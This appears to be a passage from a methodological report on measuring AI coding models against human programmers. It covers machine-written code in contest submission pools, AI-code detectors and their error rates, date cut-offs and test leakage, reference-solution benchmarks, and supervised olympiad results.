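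For example, suppose the detector flags 8% of programs from 2018, 9% from 2020 and 23% from 2024. If human style kept changing at the same rate, the false positive rate would have reached about 11% by 2024. With a sensitivity of 80%, the machine-written share π would be (0.23 − 0.11) / (0.80 − 0.11), or about 17%. Using the 2020 rate of 9% instead of 11% would give about 20%. If people have been copying the style of AI-generated code, the true false positive rate is higher than 11% and π is lower than 17%.

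A change in who uses the site could also look like AI use. Yao found that established users didn't change their practice when ChatGPT came out, and that the shift reflected who had joined the platform. Repeating the drift test on accounts active in both periods would remove the effect of newcomers' different habits. But it would miss newcomers who rely on AI, so the two versions are more useful together.

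Old problems add a further complication because their solutions are easy to find. Users may copy a published human solution, and a model may reproduce one from its training data. Removing near-identical programs limits the effect of copying. To account for memorised solutions, the researcher should measure sensitivity on the same old problems, where it may be lower than on new ones.

A drift test on old problems measures π for practice submissions, not for contests, where the rules and incentives differ. Researchers also can't run it on LeetCode's pools, because the site doesn't release the programs behind its percentiles. They could use a range of π estimated from Codeforces practice submissions, but it might well be too low for LeetCode, because chatbots could solve most LeetCode problems earlier than most Codeforces problems. A cautious study would set its maximum π for LeetCode above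 the highest Codeforces estimate and show how the result changes as that maximum rises.

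## Filtering out machine-written submissions

Researchers who have the individual submissions behind a human baseline can try to delete the machine-written ones instead of correcting the baseline for their share. They can drop the submissions that the platform has removed, run a detector on the rest, or do both. They can't apply either filter to a LeetCode runtime percentile, because LeetCode doesn't release the submissions behind it.

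### What the platforms forbid

A platform removes machine-written entries only if its rules ban them, and the bans are recent. Codeforces introduced its ban on 14 September 2024, when Mirzayanov posted the first version of *Rule Restricting the Use of AI*. The ban covers everyone in a rated round, including unofficial participants, and was still in force in April 2026. The table shows the three platforms' latest rules.

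| Contests | AI use allowed | Start of current rule |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rated rounds | Translation, minor code completion, routine code | September 2024 |
| AtCoder Beginner, Regular and Grand Contests | Translation | October 2025 |
| AtCoder short optimisation contests | Translation, approved code completion | August 2026 |
| LeetCode contests | No code generation tools or outside help | September 2024 |

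AtCoder restricted AI first in its Beginner Contests and then in its Regular Contests. *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) extended the restrictions to the top-level Grand Contests. A Grand Contest entry from the summer of 2025 could therefore be entirely machine-written without breaking a rule. The rules that AtCoder (2025) published for these contests still let people use code they generated with AI before the start, so an entry that follows the rules can include a machine-written template.

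AtCoder was more permissive in its optimisation contests. Until 29 August 2026, it broadly allowed AI and banned only automated use, such as having a model repeatedly improve a solution based on its score. *ALE-Bench* takes its human baseline from these contests, and AtCoder had no reason to remove entries that used AI within the rules.

LeetCode's *New Contest Rule (Updated in Sep 2024)*, first posted in 2020, sets penalties for using code generation tools. LeetCode gives a score of zero and a one-month ban for a first violation, and permanently closes the account after a second. In August 2026, its help centre still had an older list of violations that didn't mention these tools. Under LeetCode's *Contest Rating Rule Updates* (2026), a new user's first five contests no longer count towards the global ranking. This makes throwaway accounts less rewarding, but a new account still gets a place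 in each contest and can lower a model's position in the standings.

Because these rules leave practice alone, platform removals do little to clean a pool made up of every accepted program on a site.

### Reading the removal marks

Pan and colleagues counted removals in the Codeforces data using the verdict SKIPPED for submissions and the type OUT_OF_COMPETITION for participants. They treated contestants who had a skipped submission but stayed in the standings as milder cases.

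Both marks also have innocent meanings. Codeforces skips a contestant's earlier solution when the contestant submits a new one to the same problem, according to a reply in the forum thread *When and why does a ACed solution gets 'Skipped' ?*. In *Extra Details for "Skipped" Verdicts?*, the user pilliamw (2025) noticed that the site displayed the two cases differently after the last round of 2025, and asked Codeforces to keep the distinction, perhaps as "Obsolete" and "Disqualified".

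Codeforces lists five participant types: CONTESTANT, PRACTICE, VIRTUAL, MANAGER and OUT_OF_COMPETITION. OUT_OF_COMPETITION also covers unofficial entrants, such as people whose ratings are too high for the division. A strong unofficial entrant can therefore have this label and resubmit a solution without having cheated.

This ambiguity does little harm to a baseline. A researcher can delete every skipped submission, because each is either invalid or out of date, and keep only participants of type CONTESTANT. But skipped submissions are poor examples for training or testing a detector, because they include honest resubmissions and code that people copied from each other, as well as machine-written code.

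Data collected in the first days after a contest will miss many removals. In SirOcylder's thread *UPD. The rating finally roll back. Cheers* (2025), about Global Round 29, one commenter said that Codeforces catches only the most blatant cases during a round and processes the rest later. Another participant said the new ratings came out before many of the removals. After the last round of 2025, a commenter on ink65536's post moved from 604th to 568th, so about 6% of the people ahead of that user were no longer in the standings.

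Codeforces records a contestant's rank with each rating change, but warns that this is the rank at the time of the rating update and that later disqualifications don't change it. A study that takes ranks from these records will include the removed contestants however long it waits before collecting the data. The contest standings are a better source, and downloading them twice, a few weeks apart, shows whether removals have stopped.

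### How organisers find machine-written entries

Organisers use software to compare submissions with one another, and some platforms also look for AI-like style or hide instructions in the problem text to catch models. Moderators review borderline cases by hand, and users report suspicious accounts. Under Mirzayanov's rule for Codeforces, matching code counts as evidence of cheating unless it was public before the round. The organisers Pan and colleagues interviewed said platforms use their own AI detectors mainly in beginner contests. Higher divisions still rely on similarity checks and manual review, partly because of cost.

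This process seems to produce few false accusations. In ten recent contests on one interviewee's platform, organisers typically labelled under 2% of entrants as cheats, and they reversed only a handful of decisions out of thousands. Pan and colleagues estimate that an ordinary participant's risk of being falsely accused is well below 0.01%. That estimate counts only mistakes that organisers admitted, and organisers rarely uphold appeals in AI cases.

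Missed cases are a bigger problem for a baseline, since similarity checks can miss someone who uses a model alone. A commenter on DNR's post guessed, without a count, that cheaters still made up more than a fifth of the top 100 in Division 1 after removals.

### How detectors work

The simplest detectors measure style. They record features such as the number of lines, the length of names and how deeply statements are nested, or they count short sequences of words and symbols. A standard classifier then learns which values are typical of human-written programs and which are typical of machine-written ones.

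Other detectors start from a language model already trained on code, such as CodeBERT. Developers train it further on programs labelled "human" or "machine" so that it learns to tell the two apart. These detectors can pick up patterns that nobody thought to measure, but they can also learn accidental features of the training set, such as a template that appears mostly in one class.

Probability-based detectors don't need labelled examples. Fast-DetectGPT, for instance, uses a language model to estimate how likely each successive word or symbol in a program is compared with the alternatives. Machine-written code tends to follow the likely choices more closely than human-written code does. But standard solutions can be highly predictable even when a person wrote them.

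### Results on familiar code

The best published results come from detectors whose training data closely match the test. For *Droid*, Orel, Paul and colleagues (2025) assembled over a million programs in seven languages, with machine-written examples from 43 models. The programs came from general software, research code and algorithmic problems, including those on LeetCode and Codeforces. The team trained a detector, DroidDetect, and compared it with five existing ones.

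The table gives each detector's F1 score on the algorithmic problems. F1 combines the share of a detector's labels that are correct with the share of each class that it finds, and a perfect score is 100. The last column gives the false positive rate across all three kinds of code.

| Detector | F1, algorithmic problems | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 72 | 47% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 63 | 16% |
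| M4 | 58 | 60% |
| CoDet-M4 | 45 | 62% |
| GPTSniffer | 37 | 35% |
| DroidDetect-Base | 98 | 7% |
| DroidDetect-Large | 98 | 2% |

DroidDetect's scores are a best case, because the training and test programs came from the same collection and the same 43 models. When the team trained the smaller version only on general software, its score on algorithmic problems fell from 98 to 54. Training also transferred imperfectly between languages, with a version trained only on C and C++ scoring 74 on Python and one trained only on Python scoring 80 on C and C++.

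A detector trained on contest code can still perform poorly on it. CoDet-M4 was trained on programs from LeetCode and Codeforces but scored only 45 on Droid's algorithmic problems, perhaps partly because its machine-written examples came from just five models.

Mixed authorship lowered the scores further. *Droid* tested whether detectors could recognise a third class of code, human programs that models had completed, filled in or rewritten. DroidDetect still scored 93 on algorithmic problems, but the version trained on C and C++ scored only 56 on Python. GPTZero caught 10% of machine-written samples deliberately made to look human, and DroidDetect caught 92%. DroidDetect was trained on such samples, so its result may not carry over to other edited code.

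### Results on unfamiliar code

In *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) built a harder test of two million programs, covering 77 models and nine languages. They trained detectors on algorithmic code in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages and kinds of code as well. Random guessing scored 46, higher than Fast-DetectGPT (45), the best detector trained for the task (43) and the detectors based on large code models (26 to 34).

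Many of the failures were false positives. All six detectors that used features of program structure scored exactly 18, which is what a detector would score by calling every program machine-written if 78% of the test programs were human. The benchmark's other baseline scores imply that share. The team found human programs that every detector flagged as machine-written, but no machine-written program that every detector missed. These human programs had no obvious machine-like traits and seemed simply to differ from the human code in the training set.

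The overall scores understate how well detectors work on contest code. The average score was 63 on algorithmic code in familiar languages, 42 on algorithmic code in new languages, and only about 20 on other kinds of code. Detectors varied widely even on algorithmic code in familiar languages, with a standard deviation of 30 points. A detector trained on contest programs in the same language as the submissions might work well, but the main score its developers report is weak evidence that it will work on a particular pool of submissions.

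New models are another difficulty, though there is less evidence about them. *AICD Bench* cites results from CodeMirage, an earlier benchmark, in which some detectors scored above 80 on code from models absent from their training data. Its own test of unseen models instead measured how well detectors could identify which company's or project's family of models had written a program. The average score fell from 15 for familiar models to 5 for new ones.

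A detector's sensitivity depends heavily on which model wrote the code. The best detector, based on ModernBERT, mistook 48% of programs from the StarCoder family for human code, but only 8% of those from Gemini models and under 1% of those from OpenAI models. The OpenAI programs all came from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and the *Droid* collection contains no code from reasoning models, so these results don't show how well a detector would recognise code from the models that contestants use in late 2026.

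*AICD Bench* also tested mixed authorship, using human-written programs that a model had rewritten or completed. The ModernBERT detector labelled 58% of them as fully machine-written and correctly labelled 39% as mixed. Labelling a full rewrite as machine-written is reasonable if the aim is to identify who produced the code, but not who had the idea.

Keeping only the programs that the same detector labeled human would remove about 97% of the machine-written programs and 98% of the mixed ones, but also 23% of the human-written ones.

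### Why most flags can be wrong

When machine-written submissions are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more human submissions than machine-written ones. Suppose a detector flags 80% of machine-written submissions and 5% of human ones, and 2% of a pool of 10,000 submissions is machine-written. It would flag 160 of the 200 machine-written submissions and 490 of the 9,800 human ones, so only about 25% of its 650 flags would be correct.

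The table shows how the results change with the machine share, π.

| Machine share before filtering | Flags that are correct | Machine share after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 80% | 5.0% |
| 30% | 87% | 8.3% |

A false accusation matters a great deal to the person accused, but a baseline can still be usable after many of them. In the first example, the filter cuts the machine share from 2% to 0.4% but also removes 5% of the human submissions. If those were chosen at random, the remaining human submissions would still represent the original group.

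Removing every account with at least one flagged program discards much more human-written work than removing only the flagged programs. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written programs and its errors are independent, someone with ten human-written programs has a 40% chance of being removed. In practice the errors probably cluster, because people have consistent habits. The filter would then remove fewer people, but it would consistently remove the same kinds of people.

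When a detector is run after the platform's own removals, a smaller proportion of its flags will be correct, because machine-written submissions make up a smaller share of what remains. Its sensitivity may also fall, because the most obvious cases are already gone.

### Short solutions look alike

Some programs contain too little information to tell whether a person or a model wrote them. An easy problem may need only a loop and a condition, which most people and models will write in much the same way. LeetCode makes solutions even more alike by supplying the outer structure of the program.

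Even a better detector cannot reliably separate human solutions from machine-written ones when the programs are nearly identical. Suppose 40% of the human solutions and 40% of the machine-written solutions to a problem come from the same small set of nearly identical programs. A detector that ignores these programs can catch at most 60% of the machine-written solutions, while one that flags them all will remove 40% of the human solutions.

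Published detector scores leave out some programs that are hard to classify. *Droid* and *AICD Bench* exclude programs of fewer than six lines and remove near-duplicates, which would include any human and machine-written solutions that closely match. A researcher should therefore measure a detector's errors on short programs separately before applying it to them.

*AICD Bench* examined which parts of a program influenced the detectors and found that they gave too much weight to standard contest text, such as "class Solution", which opens LeetCode's template, and the lines that load C++ libraries. Such text gives little indication of who wrote the rest of the program. Similarity checks have a related weakness, because two honest contestants can write the same short program. A match is much stronger evidence when the program is long.

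### Mislabelled training data

Detectors are trained to recognize human code using public collections, in which some examples labeled human may be machine-written. A collection that includes recent submissions from a coding platform has the same contamination problem as the baseline the detector is meant to filter.

Older collections of human code are less likely to include machine-written programs. GPTSniffer's human training examples are functions from CodeSearchNet, a 2020 collection of GitHub code, so they predate Copilot, but they are not contest programs. The older contest solutions in *Whodunit* are more like the submissions being filtered.

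The *Droid* collection mixes code from different periods. Some of its contest code comes from CodeNet, published in 2021, and some from TACO, published in 2023. The rest comes from LeetCode and Codeforces by way of the 2025 CoDet-M4 dataset. Orel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not filter out human code written after AI assistants became popular. *AICD Bench* builds on this collection and applies the same filters, none of which uses dates. It adds human code from The Heap, a 2025 collection described as "contamination-free", but the term means that the code does not overlap with a common training set, not that people wrote it without AI.

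*Droid* tried to limit the effect of mislabelled programs by removing the 7% of human-labelled programs about which its detector was least certain, then retraining the detector. The smaller version's score for separating human, machine-written and mixed code rose from 93.9 to 94.4. This is modest support for the method, because the test labels may contain the same mistakes. Uncertain cases can also be unusual human programs, and removing those leaves the detector with fewer examples of the code it is most likely to flag wrongly.

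Wrong labels also distort a detector's measured error rates. Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is 5% and its sensitivity is 80%, but 10% of the programs labeled "human" in the test set are machine-written. It will flag 12.5% of the programs with that label (5% of the real human programs and 80% of the others), so its measured false positive rate will be 2.5 times the true rate. If it then flags 24% of a contest pool, the correction from the previous section gives a machine share of 17% instead of 25%.

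### How filtering biases a baseline

A filter with low average error rates can still make a baseline worse if the human programs it deletes, or the machine-written ones it leaves, are faster or slower than the rest.

Suppose a pool contains 8,000 human programs and 2,000 machine-written ones. The tested model's program is faster than 60% of the human programs and 50% of the machine-written ones, so its percentile in the full pool is 58. A detector with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate removes 1,600 machine-written programs and 400 human ones. The table shows the model's percentile among the remaining 8,000 under different assumptions about which programs the detector misclassifies.

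| Detector's mistakes | Percentile after filtering |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to speed | 59.5 |
| 340 of the 400 deleted human programs are faster than the model's | 61.8 |
| All 400 missed machine-written programs are faster than the model's | 57.0 |

The correct answer is 60. Filtering helps in the first case. In the second, it replaces an error of 2 points with one of nearly 2 points in the other direction, and in the third it makes the result worse. The error rates are the same in every case, so a researcher can't use them to tell which case applies.

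Filters may well delete unusually good human work. Coaches and organisers interviewed by Pan and colleagues described long English variable names, detailed comments and overengineered solutions to easy tasks as signs of AI use. A careful programmer may write code with all these features. The interviewees also treated sudden improvement as suspicious, which could count against someone who had practised hard or had a very good day.

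Filters can also wrongly flag specialists. One organiser looked for accounts that solved the hardest problem but skipped easier ones. In the thread about Global Round 29, a commenter who was strong in number theory described working out the mathematics of problem G on paper in about 30 minutes, but lacked the coding experience to finish it. Someone with the same strengths and a little more programming practice could have produced the pattern the organiser was looking for.

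Deleting a few strong people raises a top model's rating a lot. In the earlier example, 1,000 people are rated 1500 and 10 of them finish ahead of the model. If a filter wrongly deletes two of those 10, the model's rating rises by about 39 points, from 2298 to 2337. Deleting two people lower in the standings would hardly change it.

The direction of the bias can also vary between groups of programmers. *Droid* and *AICD Bench* excluded programs whose descriptive comments were not in English, so their error rates are weak evidence about people who comment in Russian, Chinese or Japanese. If a detector flags code with comments in those languages more often, filtering with it will change the baseline's mix of countries as well as its level of skill.

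Edited machine-written code is harder to detect, so it makes up a larger share of what remains after filtering. The people who edit it may understand the problem better and improve the program. The remaining machine-written code could therefore be faster than the code the filter removed, as in the last row of the table.

The old submissions used to calibrate a detector can also reveal part of this bias. If filtering a pool from before June 2021 changes a fixed program's percentile, the cause must be the human programs that the filter deletes. A rise from 60 to 63, for example, means the filter is removing too many fast human programs and needs a different threshold or more varied training data. This test can't measure the effect of machine-written programs that the filter misses, because the old pool contains hardly any.

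## Replacing the pool with older human code or fixed reference programs

The old submissions that researchers use to test a filter can also serve as the human baseline. If every program in the baseline dates from before capable coding models, nobody has to work out which ones a machine wrote. Researchers can also drop the pool and compare the model with a fixed set of reference programs. Both alternatives are easier to inspect than a live pool, but they change what researchers can conclude about people.

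### Choosing a cut-off date

A date cut-off should apply to when the code was submitted, not when the problem was published, because old problems still attract new submissions. This is possible with Codeforces, which dates each submission, but not with LeetCode's percentiles, which combine submissions from all dates.

The table compares three possible cut-offs.

| Keep submissions from before | Event | What can still get in |
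|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2021 | GitHub Copilot's preview begins | Almost no machine-written code |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Code written with Copilot's help |
| 14 September 2024 | Codeforces restricts AI, in the month o1 appears | Nearly two years of ChatGPT output |

The 2021 date is the safest. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, earlier models had solved only about 1–5% of the problems in existing collections, so even someone with access to such a model could rarely have gotten a working contest solution from it.

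Moving the cut-off to November 2022 adds 17 months of submissions. AlphaCode could solve about a third of new contest problems by then, but DeepMind had not released it and had named the accounts it used. The main risk is code that people wrote with Copilot's help.

A cut-off in September 2024 is much riskier, especially for practice submissions. In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023. The table shows how often at least one of GPT-4's five attempts passed, for problems published before and after its training data ended in September 2021.

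| Difficulty rating | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| 800–1100 | 94% | 20% |
| 1200–1600 | 69% | 3% |
| 1700–2400 | 21% | 0.9% |

GPT-4 was therefore far more useful to someone practising on old problems than to someone cheating in a live contest. Stronger models appeared before September 2024, so the figures for newer problems understate what contestants could do with AI help by then. The 2024 cut-off is defensible only for official contest entries on harder problems.

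### CodeContests as a human baseline

CodeContests, the collection DeepMind released with AlphaCode, nearly meets the earliest cut-off. Its entire training set was public by 14 July 2021, two weeks after Copilot's preview began. Its validation and test problems are slightly newer, but they make up only 2% of the total. The average training problem has about 130 correct C++ programs and a similar number in Python, which is enough to calculate a percentile.

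*The Illusion of Safety* uses CodeContests to test whether AI-generated C++ is less safe than human code. The researchers took up to two accepted human programs for each of 851 tasks, which gave them 1,695. Three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) each attempted every task three times and produced 7,223 usable programs, bringing the total to 8,918.

The team ran the programs on the tasks' public tests and looked for unsafe code in three ways. Static analysis tools, such as cppcheck, search the source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Sanitizers report memory errors and integer overflows while a program runs. ESBMC, a model checker, searches for any input that would cause an error within a limited number of loop repetitions.

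The table's last column gives the odds of a problem in AI code divided by the odds in human code, after the team's statistical adjustments.

| Check | AI programs flagged | Human programs flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 9.3% | 2.6% | 2.15 |
| cppcheck | 38% | 45% | 0.68 |
| ESBMC, where it reached a verdict | 57% | 60% | 0.75 |

AI code did worse under the sanitizers but better under cppcheck and ESBMC. The sanitizer result is the strongest evidence of real faults, because those errors occurred when the programs ran. Most cppcheck warnings concerned code quality, and many ESBMC failures involved inputs that the problem statements rule out.

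However, the study used only human programs that had passed a platform's judge, while its AI programs included failures. Among programs that ran at least one public test, 75% of the human ones passed them all, compared with 19% of the AI ones. Among those that passed every test, the sanitizers flagged 3.6% of human programs and 1.8% of AI programs. The researchers note that the passing AI programs are a small, unusual group, and they adjust for test results instead of relying on this comparison. The study is better evidence about unchecked AI output than about AI code that already works.

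Modern tools can also fail to read old human code. In the study, 84% of the human programs included a header file that contestants use to load the whole C++ standard library at once. ESBMC couldn't read programs with this header, so it initially rejected 90% of the human programs but only 23% of Gemma's, none of which used it. Replacing the header and making two other harmless edits raised the share of human programs with a verdict from 7% to 59%. Without those edits, the human baseline would have consisted of programs by the few contestants with unusual coding habits.

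The researchers can't rule out AI-assisted human solutions or test leakage, but they don't attribute the sanitizer gap to either. Both problems would probably make the groups look more alike, since some "human" code would be machine-written and some AI code would copy human solutions. For example, if 5% of the human programs were machine-written and had the same error rate as the AI programs, the true human error rate would be 2.2% instead of 2.6%. This makes the gap more trustworthy than a finding of no difference would have been. The result applies to three mid-sized open models and to people who solved contest problems in or before 2021.

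### Clean human code or unseen problems

An early cut-off creates a conflict, because the old problems with the cleanest human code are also the ones most exposed to test leakage.

GPT-4's results show how large the effect of test leakage can be. Huang and colleagues found that its success rate with one attempt per problem fell from 78% on easy problems from before September 2021 to 11% on later ones, and from 42% to 0.6% on medium problems. The difficulty ranges are the same in both periods, and the drop coincides with the end of GPT-4's training data, so leakage is a much better explanation than a sudden change in the problems. CodeContests' training set ends two months before that cutoff, so GPT-4's results were least trustworthy on the problems with the cleanest human solutions.

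Leakage can distort a speed comparison as well as a success rate. Suppose a model's programs run faster than 60% of old human programs on average. If the model has memorised fast solutions to a third of the problems and its programs outrun 90% of the human ones there, they outrun only 45% on the rest. The 60% figure would be a poor guide to the model's performance on new problems, even if people wrote every program in the baseline.

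It is less clear how much leakage affects current models. *EFFIBENCH-X* (Qing, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used problems mainly from after October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, and GPT-4o still solved 44% of them. The study didn't test GPT-4o on matching older problems, so the result shows that it can solve some new problems but not how much worse, if at all, it does on them.

*DSEffi-Bench* (Gong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough comparison for newer models. Its 1,000 data science tasks are built from questions posted on the programming site Stack Overflow between 2021 and 2025. GPT-5.4 solved 66.9% of all the tasks and 63.5% of a set of 304 newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 61.3% of all the tasks and 63.5% of the newer set. Neither model's score collapsed as GPT-4's did, but this is not a proper leakage test, because the newer questions may also have been in the models'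 training data.

For models that solve nearly every problem, leakage may affect the speed of their code more than its correctness. Rua and colleagues warn that the LeetCode problems in PerfArena are almost certainly in the models' training data, along with many of the fastest solutions. A model could score well by reproducing one of those solutions. A useful test would compare the speed of a current model's code with that of human code on problems of similar difficulty from before and after the model's training cut-off.

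### Rerunning old human programs

Old human programs are most useful when a researcher reruns them on the same machine as the model's programs, which removes the inconsistent timings that affect LeetCode percentiles. The researcher takes accepted programs from before the cut-off, keeps one per person, compiles them with the same settings as the model's code and runs everything on the same inputs. The model's percentile is the share of these human programs that run more slowly than its own.

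A dedicated machine can make the measurements quite precise. Rua and colleagues timed each program seven times, and for their LeetCode problems the times typically varied by only 1.3%. They treated two programs as tied if their average times differed by less than 1.7%.

Finding suitable inputs is harder. Codeforces doesn't show the full text of tests longer than about 400 characters, so public copies lack many of the large inputs that separate fast programs from slow ones. The CodeContests team created extra tests by altering existing inputs and keeping those for which 30 correct solutions gave the same output. When the team manually checked 50 model-written programs that had passed, 4% gave wrong answers, but 46% were either wrong or too slow. The tests are adequate for checking answers, but a researcher comparing speed would need to add inputs near the problem's maximum size.

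Rerunning programs doesn't prevent leakage. Researchers can reduce it by rewording the tasks, as Gong and colleagues did, or by discarding model programs that closely match a published solution. Neither step removes it entirely, because a model may still match a reworded task to the original problem and write the known algorithm in different code.

### Fresh solutions and results for two periods

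Researchers can avoid both machine-written submissions and problems the model saw in training by writing new problems, having people solve them without AI, and testing the model before publishing anything. Cost usually limits such a baseline to a few people and problems, although in-person contests can supply larger baselines.

An easier approach is to report two results, one comparing the model against old human code on old problems and one comparing it against recent submissions on new problems. Suppose a model beats 60% of the old human programs and 48% of the recent pool. Leakage probably makes the 60% too high. If the machine-written entries in the recent pool are harder to beat than the human ones, the 48% is too low, and the share of unaided people the model would beat on new problems lies between the two figures. If the machine-written entries are easier to beat, both figures are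 too high.

A sample of machine-written solutions to the new problems can help show which situation applies. The researcher should also match the two sets of problems by difficulty and programming language, because differences in either could account for the 12-point gap. Even then, the people using the platform may have become better or worse programmers between the two periods.

### The fastest public solution as a reference

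A fixed reference program doesn't change as new submissions arrive, and other researchers can inspect and rerun it. In EffiBench-X, Qing and colleagues collected what they call human-expert solutions to 623 problems, mostly from LeetCode and AtCoder, in six programming languages. The solutions come from discussion forums, accepted submissions, GitHub and public datasets. The running-time reference is the fastest solution the team had for each problem and language, because they wanted an optimised standard rather than average human performance.

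A model's score on a problem is the reference program's running time divided by that of the model's program. The score can't exceed 1, and an incorrect program gets zero. If the reference takes one second and the model's program takes two, the score is 0.5.

Qwen3-32B had the best average score, 62%, which the team describes as 62% of human efficiency. Most of the shortfall came from failed problems rather than slow code. Dividing each model's score by its success rate gives its average score on the problems it solved.

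| Model | Overall speed score | Problems solved | Average score when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62% | 70% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 73% | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48% | 56% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 79% | 60% |

Qwen3-32B lost about 30 points to failures and only 8 to slower programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved more problems, but its correct programs were much slower relative to the references.

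The number of human-written references is also uncertain. The problems mostly date from after ChatGPT's release, and Qing and colleagues describe checking solutions for correctness and speed but not for authorship. Choosing the fastest solution can make contamination worse, because one fast machine-written program can replace every human solution to a problem. Where the team had no solution in a language, it asked OpenAI's o3-mini to translate one while keeping the algorithm, so the code in those references is machine-written. These translations could also affect comparisons between languages, since a slow one makes the tested models look better.

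Contamination matters less when a model beats the reference. If a program is faster than the fastest solution in a mixed collection, it is also faster than every human solution in it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the reference on 21% of tasks. Where the reference wasn't a translation, those wins support the claim that the model's program was faster than all the human code the team collected. Losing to the reference shows much less, since the model's program might still be faster than most people's, and the reference might not be human-written.

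### References from known authors

DSEffi-Bench is clearer about who wrote its reference solutions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned Stack Overflow questions into task descriptions and tests, but two of the benchmark's authors, each with more than five years of data science experience, wrote the solutions. Each studied the answer the questioner had accepted and wrote their own version, then the two chose the faster version or combined them.

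About 17.5% of the final references faithfully follow the accepted answer's method, 32.2% refine it, and 50.3% use a different approach. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that some recent answers may contain AI-generated or AI-assisted material. AI could therefore have influenced the references through those answers in up to half of the tasks, although people probably wrote many of the answers, especially those from before ChatGPT.

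The benchmark scores speed on a logarithmic scale between the slowest and fastest correct programs for a task. If t is a program's running time, its score is:

(log t_slowest − log t) / (log t_slowest − log t_fastest)

If the slowest program takes 1,000 milliseconds and the fastest takes 10, a program that takes 100 scores 0.5. The human references averaged 86.6%, compared with 73.6% for Kimi-K2.5, the model with the highest score on the tasks it solved.

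This 13-point lead doesn't mean that typical programmers write faster code than the models. The human average covers all 1,000 tasks, while Kimi's covers only the 402 it solved. The team also had an existing answer to work from and was trying to write fast code, whereas the models were asked only for a correct solution. The team also discarded tasks on which its own solution had no clear speed advantage over a simple approach, which favours the human side.

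A follow-up experiment suggests that the instructions matter a lot. The team showed Kimi-K2.5 which parts of its correct programs took the most time, gave it a guide to common causes of slow code, and let it revise the programs. Its score rose to 88.3%, slightly above the human average, though still on a smaller set of tasks.

The human score can also change even if the human code doesn't, because models wrote nearly all the programs that set the scale. Suppose the human program is the fastest at 10 milliseconds and the slowest program takes 1,000. If a new model writes a program that takes 1 millisecond, the human score falls from 100% to 67%. Publishing the running times, or the ratio between human and model times, avoids this problem.

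DSEffi-Bench supports the narrow claim that two specialists with access to an existing answer generally wrote faster code than models that weren't asked to optimise. It can't show what share of data scientists a model outperforms.

### Model-written references

PerfArena uses model-written programs as references instead of human ones. For each problem, language and measure, the reference is the best correct program that any of the 13 tested models produced in a campaign that ended on 4 November 2026. Rua and colleagues have frozen this set so that later models don't change the existing scores.

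On the LeetCode problems, GPT-6 Astra's programs took on average 1.73 times as long as the references. GPT-6 Astra was the fastest model overall, but each reference was the best of up to 13 attempts, so even the fastest model fell well short. The ratio allows a fair comparison between models, but it doesn't support claims about people, such as that GPT-6 Astra was 73% slower than an expert.

The team looked for human programs but found no set that covered all its problems. Its main LeetCode collection had human solutions only in Python. The largest open multi-language collection covered at most 29 of the 99 problems in most of the languages tested. It also didn't record where its solutions came from. Human programs exist for the ten heavier computing tasks, but many are tuned to particular hardware and wouldn't run unchanged on the team's machine.

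The Python solutions could still provide a limited human comparison. PerfArena's software is public, so a researcher could run the solutions under the same conditions as the models' programs and report the running-time ratios. If the solutions can be dated to before mid-2021, the result would support a claim about human code in that collection. The claim would apply only to Python, and the models would still have an advantage because the problems were probably in their training data.

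## Replacing the pool with supervised contestants or recruited programmers

Old programs show how people coded before capable models existed, but not how people do on new problems. To measure that without including machine-written submissions, researchers need results from people who were watched as they worked. They can use the results of a supervised contest, or recruit programmers and monitor them.

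### How supervised contests keep AI out

The organisers of a supervised contest check who is competing, control the computers and cut off outside help. The 2026 rules of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the world championship for secondary school students, require contestants to wear ID badges and sit at assigned workstations. Contestants may connect only to the grading system, and even a single "ping", a command that tests a network connection, can lead to disqualification. The rules ban phones, watches, earphones, storage devices and printed notes, and staff inspect any keyboard or mouse that a contestant wants to bring. Anyone who has seen the next day's problems must avoid all contact with the contestants until the session ends.

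The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) uses similar controls for university teams. At its 2026 European championship, teams of three compete in person and share one computer. BAPC, a regional contest that follows the rules of the ICPC World Finals, bans all electronic devices and requires teams to use the keyboard and mouse provided. Teams can bring up to 25 pages of printed notes. These could include machine-written code, but only code prepared before the team saw the problems.

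Pan and colleagues conclude that searches at the door and isolated networks virtually eliminate outside help, including AI. That applies to the finals and other on-site rounds. Earlier rounds may be online, and Pan and colleagues mention AI scandals at national contests. But online rounds can still be supervised. The International Advanced Tournament in Informatics lets teams compete from a university laboratory, office or hotel, but requires a proctor at each site throughout.

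Cheating in an online qualifier can change who reaches a supervised final, but not how they perform there. A researcher who uses only the final's results therefore has a human baseline free of machine-written code, even if some submissions in the qualifying rounds contained it.

### LiveOIBench

*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of olympiad results for testing models. It contains 403 problems from 72 contests run by 14 olympiads between 2023 and 2025, along with the organisers' own tests and, where available, the contestants' official results. GPT-5 did best of the 34 models, outscoring an average of 81.76% of human contestants. That average was 97% in the easiest group of contests and 74% in the hardest.

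Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and only the best one counted. IOI contestants get more attempts, since they can submit 50 programs per problem and see how each one scored before writing the next.

Not all of the contests were supervised. The table shows what is known about how the olympiads run them.

| Olympiad | Contests | Format | Human results |
|---|---|---|---|
| International (IOI) | 2 | In person | Yes |
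| Central European | 2 | In person | Yes |
| Asia-Pacific | 2 | Online, from supervised sites | Yes |
| International Advanced Tournament | 2 | Online teams need a proctored site | No |
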